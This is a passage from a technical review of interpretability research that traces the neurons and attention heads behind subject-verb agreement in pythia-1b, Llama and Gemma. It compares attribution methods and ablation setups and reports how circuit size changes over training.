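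The models learned the task by step 2,000 of 143,000. At that point, pythia-1b chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. The number of neurons behind this behaviour changed far more than accuracy did. To measure that number, the researchers ranked neurons at the subject position with RelP and estimated how many they needed for both necessity and sufficiency (defined below) to reach 50%.

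| Training step | Subject neurons needed in pythia-1b |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 |
| 5,000 | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42 |
| 18,000 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 41 |
| 143,000 | 31 |

In eight of the smaller models, the number fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. In the other two, it jumped back up when training became unstable, and one of them ended with 255. The attention heads that carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the last word often changed as well. In pythia-1b, two heads in the last layer carried most of this information early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 carried most of it.

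### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final version of pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a circuit from that head and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, and most barely activate on singular nouns but activate strongly on plural ones. The other eight act at the last word, where they raise or lower the logits of particular verb forms.

Let G be the average logit difference in favour of the correct verb, which is 3.48 in the intact model. The researchers define

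necessity = (G − G after replacing the circuit's activations with averages) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping in the partner sentence's activations) / (G − G on the partner sentence).

Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduces the difference to 0.76, so the necessity is 78%. Swapping them with those from the partner sentence reverses the difference to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the partner sentence itself, so the sufficiency is 83%. Ablating or swapping the head together with all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the same layers and positions raises necessity only slightly, to 83%, and sufficiency to 88%.

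The two measures overlap. If effects were additive, averaging would remove half as much as swapping, but the formula for necessity also divides by half as much, so the two percentages would be equal. Neither test shows whether the circuit could work without the other neurons, because both leave those neurons running. A separate experiment came closer by leaving the circuit alone and replacing the activations of the other neurons in those layers and positions with values from random sentences. The logit difference stayed at 3.54 even when the random sentence's subject had the opposite grammatical number, so these other neurons add very little information about number.

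Much of the circuit's score comes from the attention head, which reaches 67% necessity and 68% sufficiency without the 18 neurons. The researchers also built the circuit partly by hand, choosing the head, collecting 21 candidate neurons with RelP and another method, and removing the three that mattered least. They present the result as the main channel for agreement, not the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number.

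### Direct and total effects in the ranking

Yao and colleagues scored each neuron by blocking gradients through all other MLP layers but letting them pass through attention. They call this direct scoring, although it is broader than the direct effect that an output coefficient measures. A score limited to that direct effect would be zero for all ten subject neurons. They then repeated the ranking with total-effect scoring, which also lets gradients pass through later MLP layers.

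The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 circuit neurons were in the top 35 of both. The table shows how much the top 16 neurons in each ranking add to the attention heads alone, as a share of what 1,024 neurons add.

| Training step | Scoring | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Direct | 12.2% | 17.8% |
| 2,000 | Total effect | 10.8% | 16.2% |
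| 143,000 | Direct | 51.7% | 64.6% |
| 143,000 | Total effect | 54.9% | 66.3% |

The circuit therefore becomes more concentrated under either method. Farther down the list, however, a neuron's rank depends on whether the method counts its effect through later neurons. A ranking by integrated gradients also put all 18 neurons in its top 35. None of these comparisons included a ranking by output coefficient alone.

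### Neurons that oppose the right verb

Five of the eight neurons at the last word work against agreement, and four of these five are in the last layer. They resemble the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in the final layers of GPT-2 and Pythia. Replacing all five with their averages increases the logit difference by 24.7%. A search that only maximized the logit difference would leave them out, making the model look more confident than it is.

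This problem is much larger in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which trains the ranking itself. The method gives every neuron an adjustable score. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size k, keeps roughly the k neurons with the highest scores, and moves the others towards their activations on the partner sentence. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the preference for the correct verb. The paper tests the method on Llama's neurons with the same four kinds of agreement sentence.

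The table reports two measures, each averaged over the four kinds of sentence. The first is faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes, which would be about 1 if every circuit matched the intact model. The second, compactness, is the share of sentences on which a circuit ranks the right verb above the wrong one, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count for more.

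| Ranking | Average faithfulness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.81 | 0.68 |
| Learned, all sizes equally likely | 6.50 | 0.63 |
| Learned, small sizes more likely | 4.66 | 0.69 |

A faithfulness of 6.50 means that the circuits' preference is several times as strong as the model's, probably because the ranking puts opposing neurons last. As a description of the model, this is no better than a faithfulness of 1. *Matryoshka Attribution* notes that it can also hide failures, because values far above 1 at some circuit sizes offset values below 1 at others. Measured by compactness, the best learned ranking hardly improves on integrated gradients, so simple gradient scores were already about as good at finding small sets of neurons that select the right verb.

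The paper's results are less favourable to gradient rules like RelP. AttnLRP, a similar rule that also sends gradients through the attention patterns, had an average compactness of 0.65 on the agreement neurons, slightly below integrated gradients. In a separate benchmark that ranked whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP itself had an average faithfulness of 0.72, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP's advantage in the earlier study may therefore not hold for other units, tasks and ablations.

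### Sparsified MLPs against transcoders

Subject-verb agreement is a single narrow task, but Shabalin and Piotrowski asked whether a few neurons at a time could replace an MLP on text in general, and compared them with transcoders. At each position, they kept only the neurons with the largest activations, typically about 50, and set the others to zero. This selection uses activations and ignores output weights, whereas a ranking by coefficients does the opposite.

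In Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons alone reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than a constant would, and the model's predictions changed considerably. Training a single matrix to correct these neurons' output brought the predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the MLP's output vector was still less accurate. This shows that the most active neurons contain most of the information the model needs for its predictions, but the original model may still use the other neurons, since the matrix may make up for their absence.

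Transcoders represented specific concepts better than neurons did. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for the single neuron or transcoder feature that best detected each phrase. Although the neurons' average AUROC was high, at 0.988, the text on which each neuron fired most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, it did in 75.6% of cases.

Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that closely matched these neurons. Ablating the features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

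### How far the numbers depend on the test

The size of a circuit depends on how researchers ablate the neurons outside it. Replacing activations with zeros removes a neuron's constant contribution, while replacing them with averages preserves it. Arora and colleagues repeated their unpaired experiment with zeros instead of averages. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. This supports the comparison between methods, but the figure of about 200 neurons comes from an experiment with paired sentences and averages, and could change with a different setup.

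As in the study of arithmetic in Llama3-8B, the averages still carry general information. Here they indicate that a verb should follow, so the 200 neurons only have to supply the subject's number. Other neurons may be essential for predicting a verb at all, but they are left out of the circuit if their activations hardly vary within the template. Yao and colleagues had a related problem with the first layer of pythia-1b. Replacing that layer's neuron activations at the subject with their averages made predictions much worse, so they left the layer out of their analysis. They suggested that it constructs the number information that the circuit then carries.

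The number of subject neurons also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 70% instead of 50%, the number in pythia-1b rises again at the end of training. Yao and colleagues think this is because the final model relies more on neurons at the last word, which the count leaves out. Their 18 neurons aren't comparable to Llama's 200, because the smaller circuit includes an attention head, has lower scores and covers only some of the layers and positions.

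Redundancy is less of a concern here than in the toy transformer, because a completeness close to 0 rules out a second, separate set of neurons that could produce the behaviour on its own. There might still be other good circuits that share many neurons with the one found.

Tests on new sentences do not depend on these choices. The 18-neuron circuit had 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, and 85% sufficiency on 36 pairs of verb forms that the researchers had not used to find it. But when they added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell from 83% to 42%. The model still strongly preferred the correct verb form in these sentences, so it must have also relied on other components. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the last word work mainly when that word is a noun.
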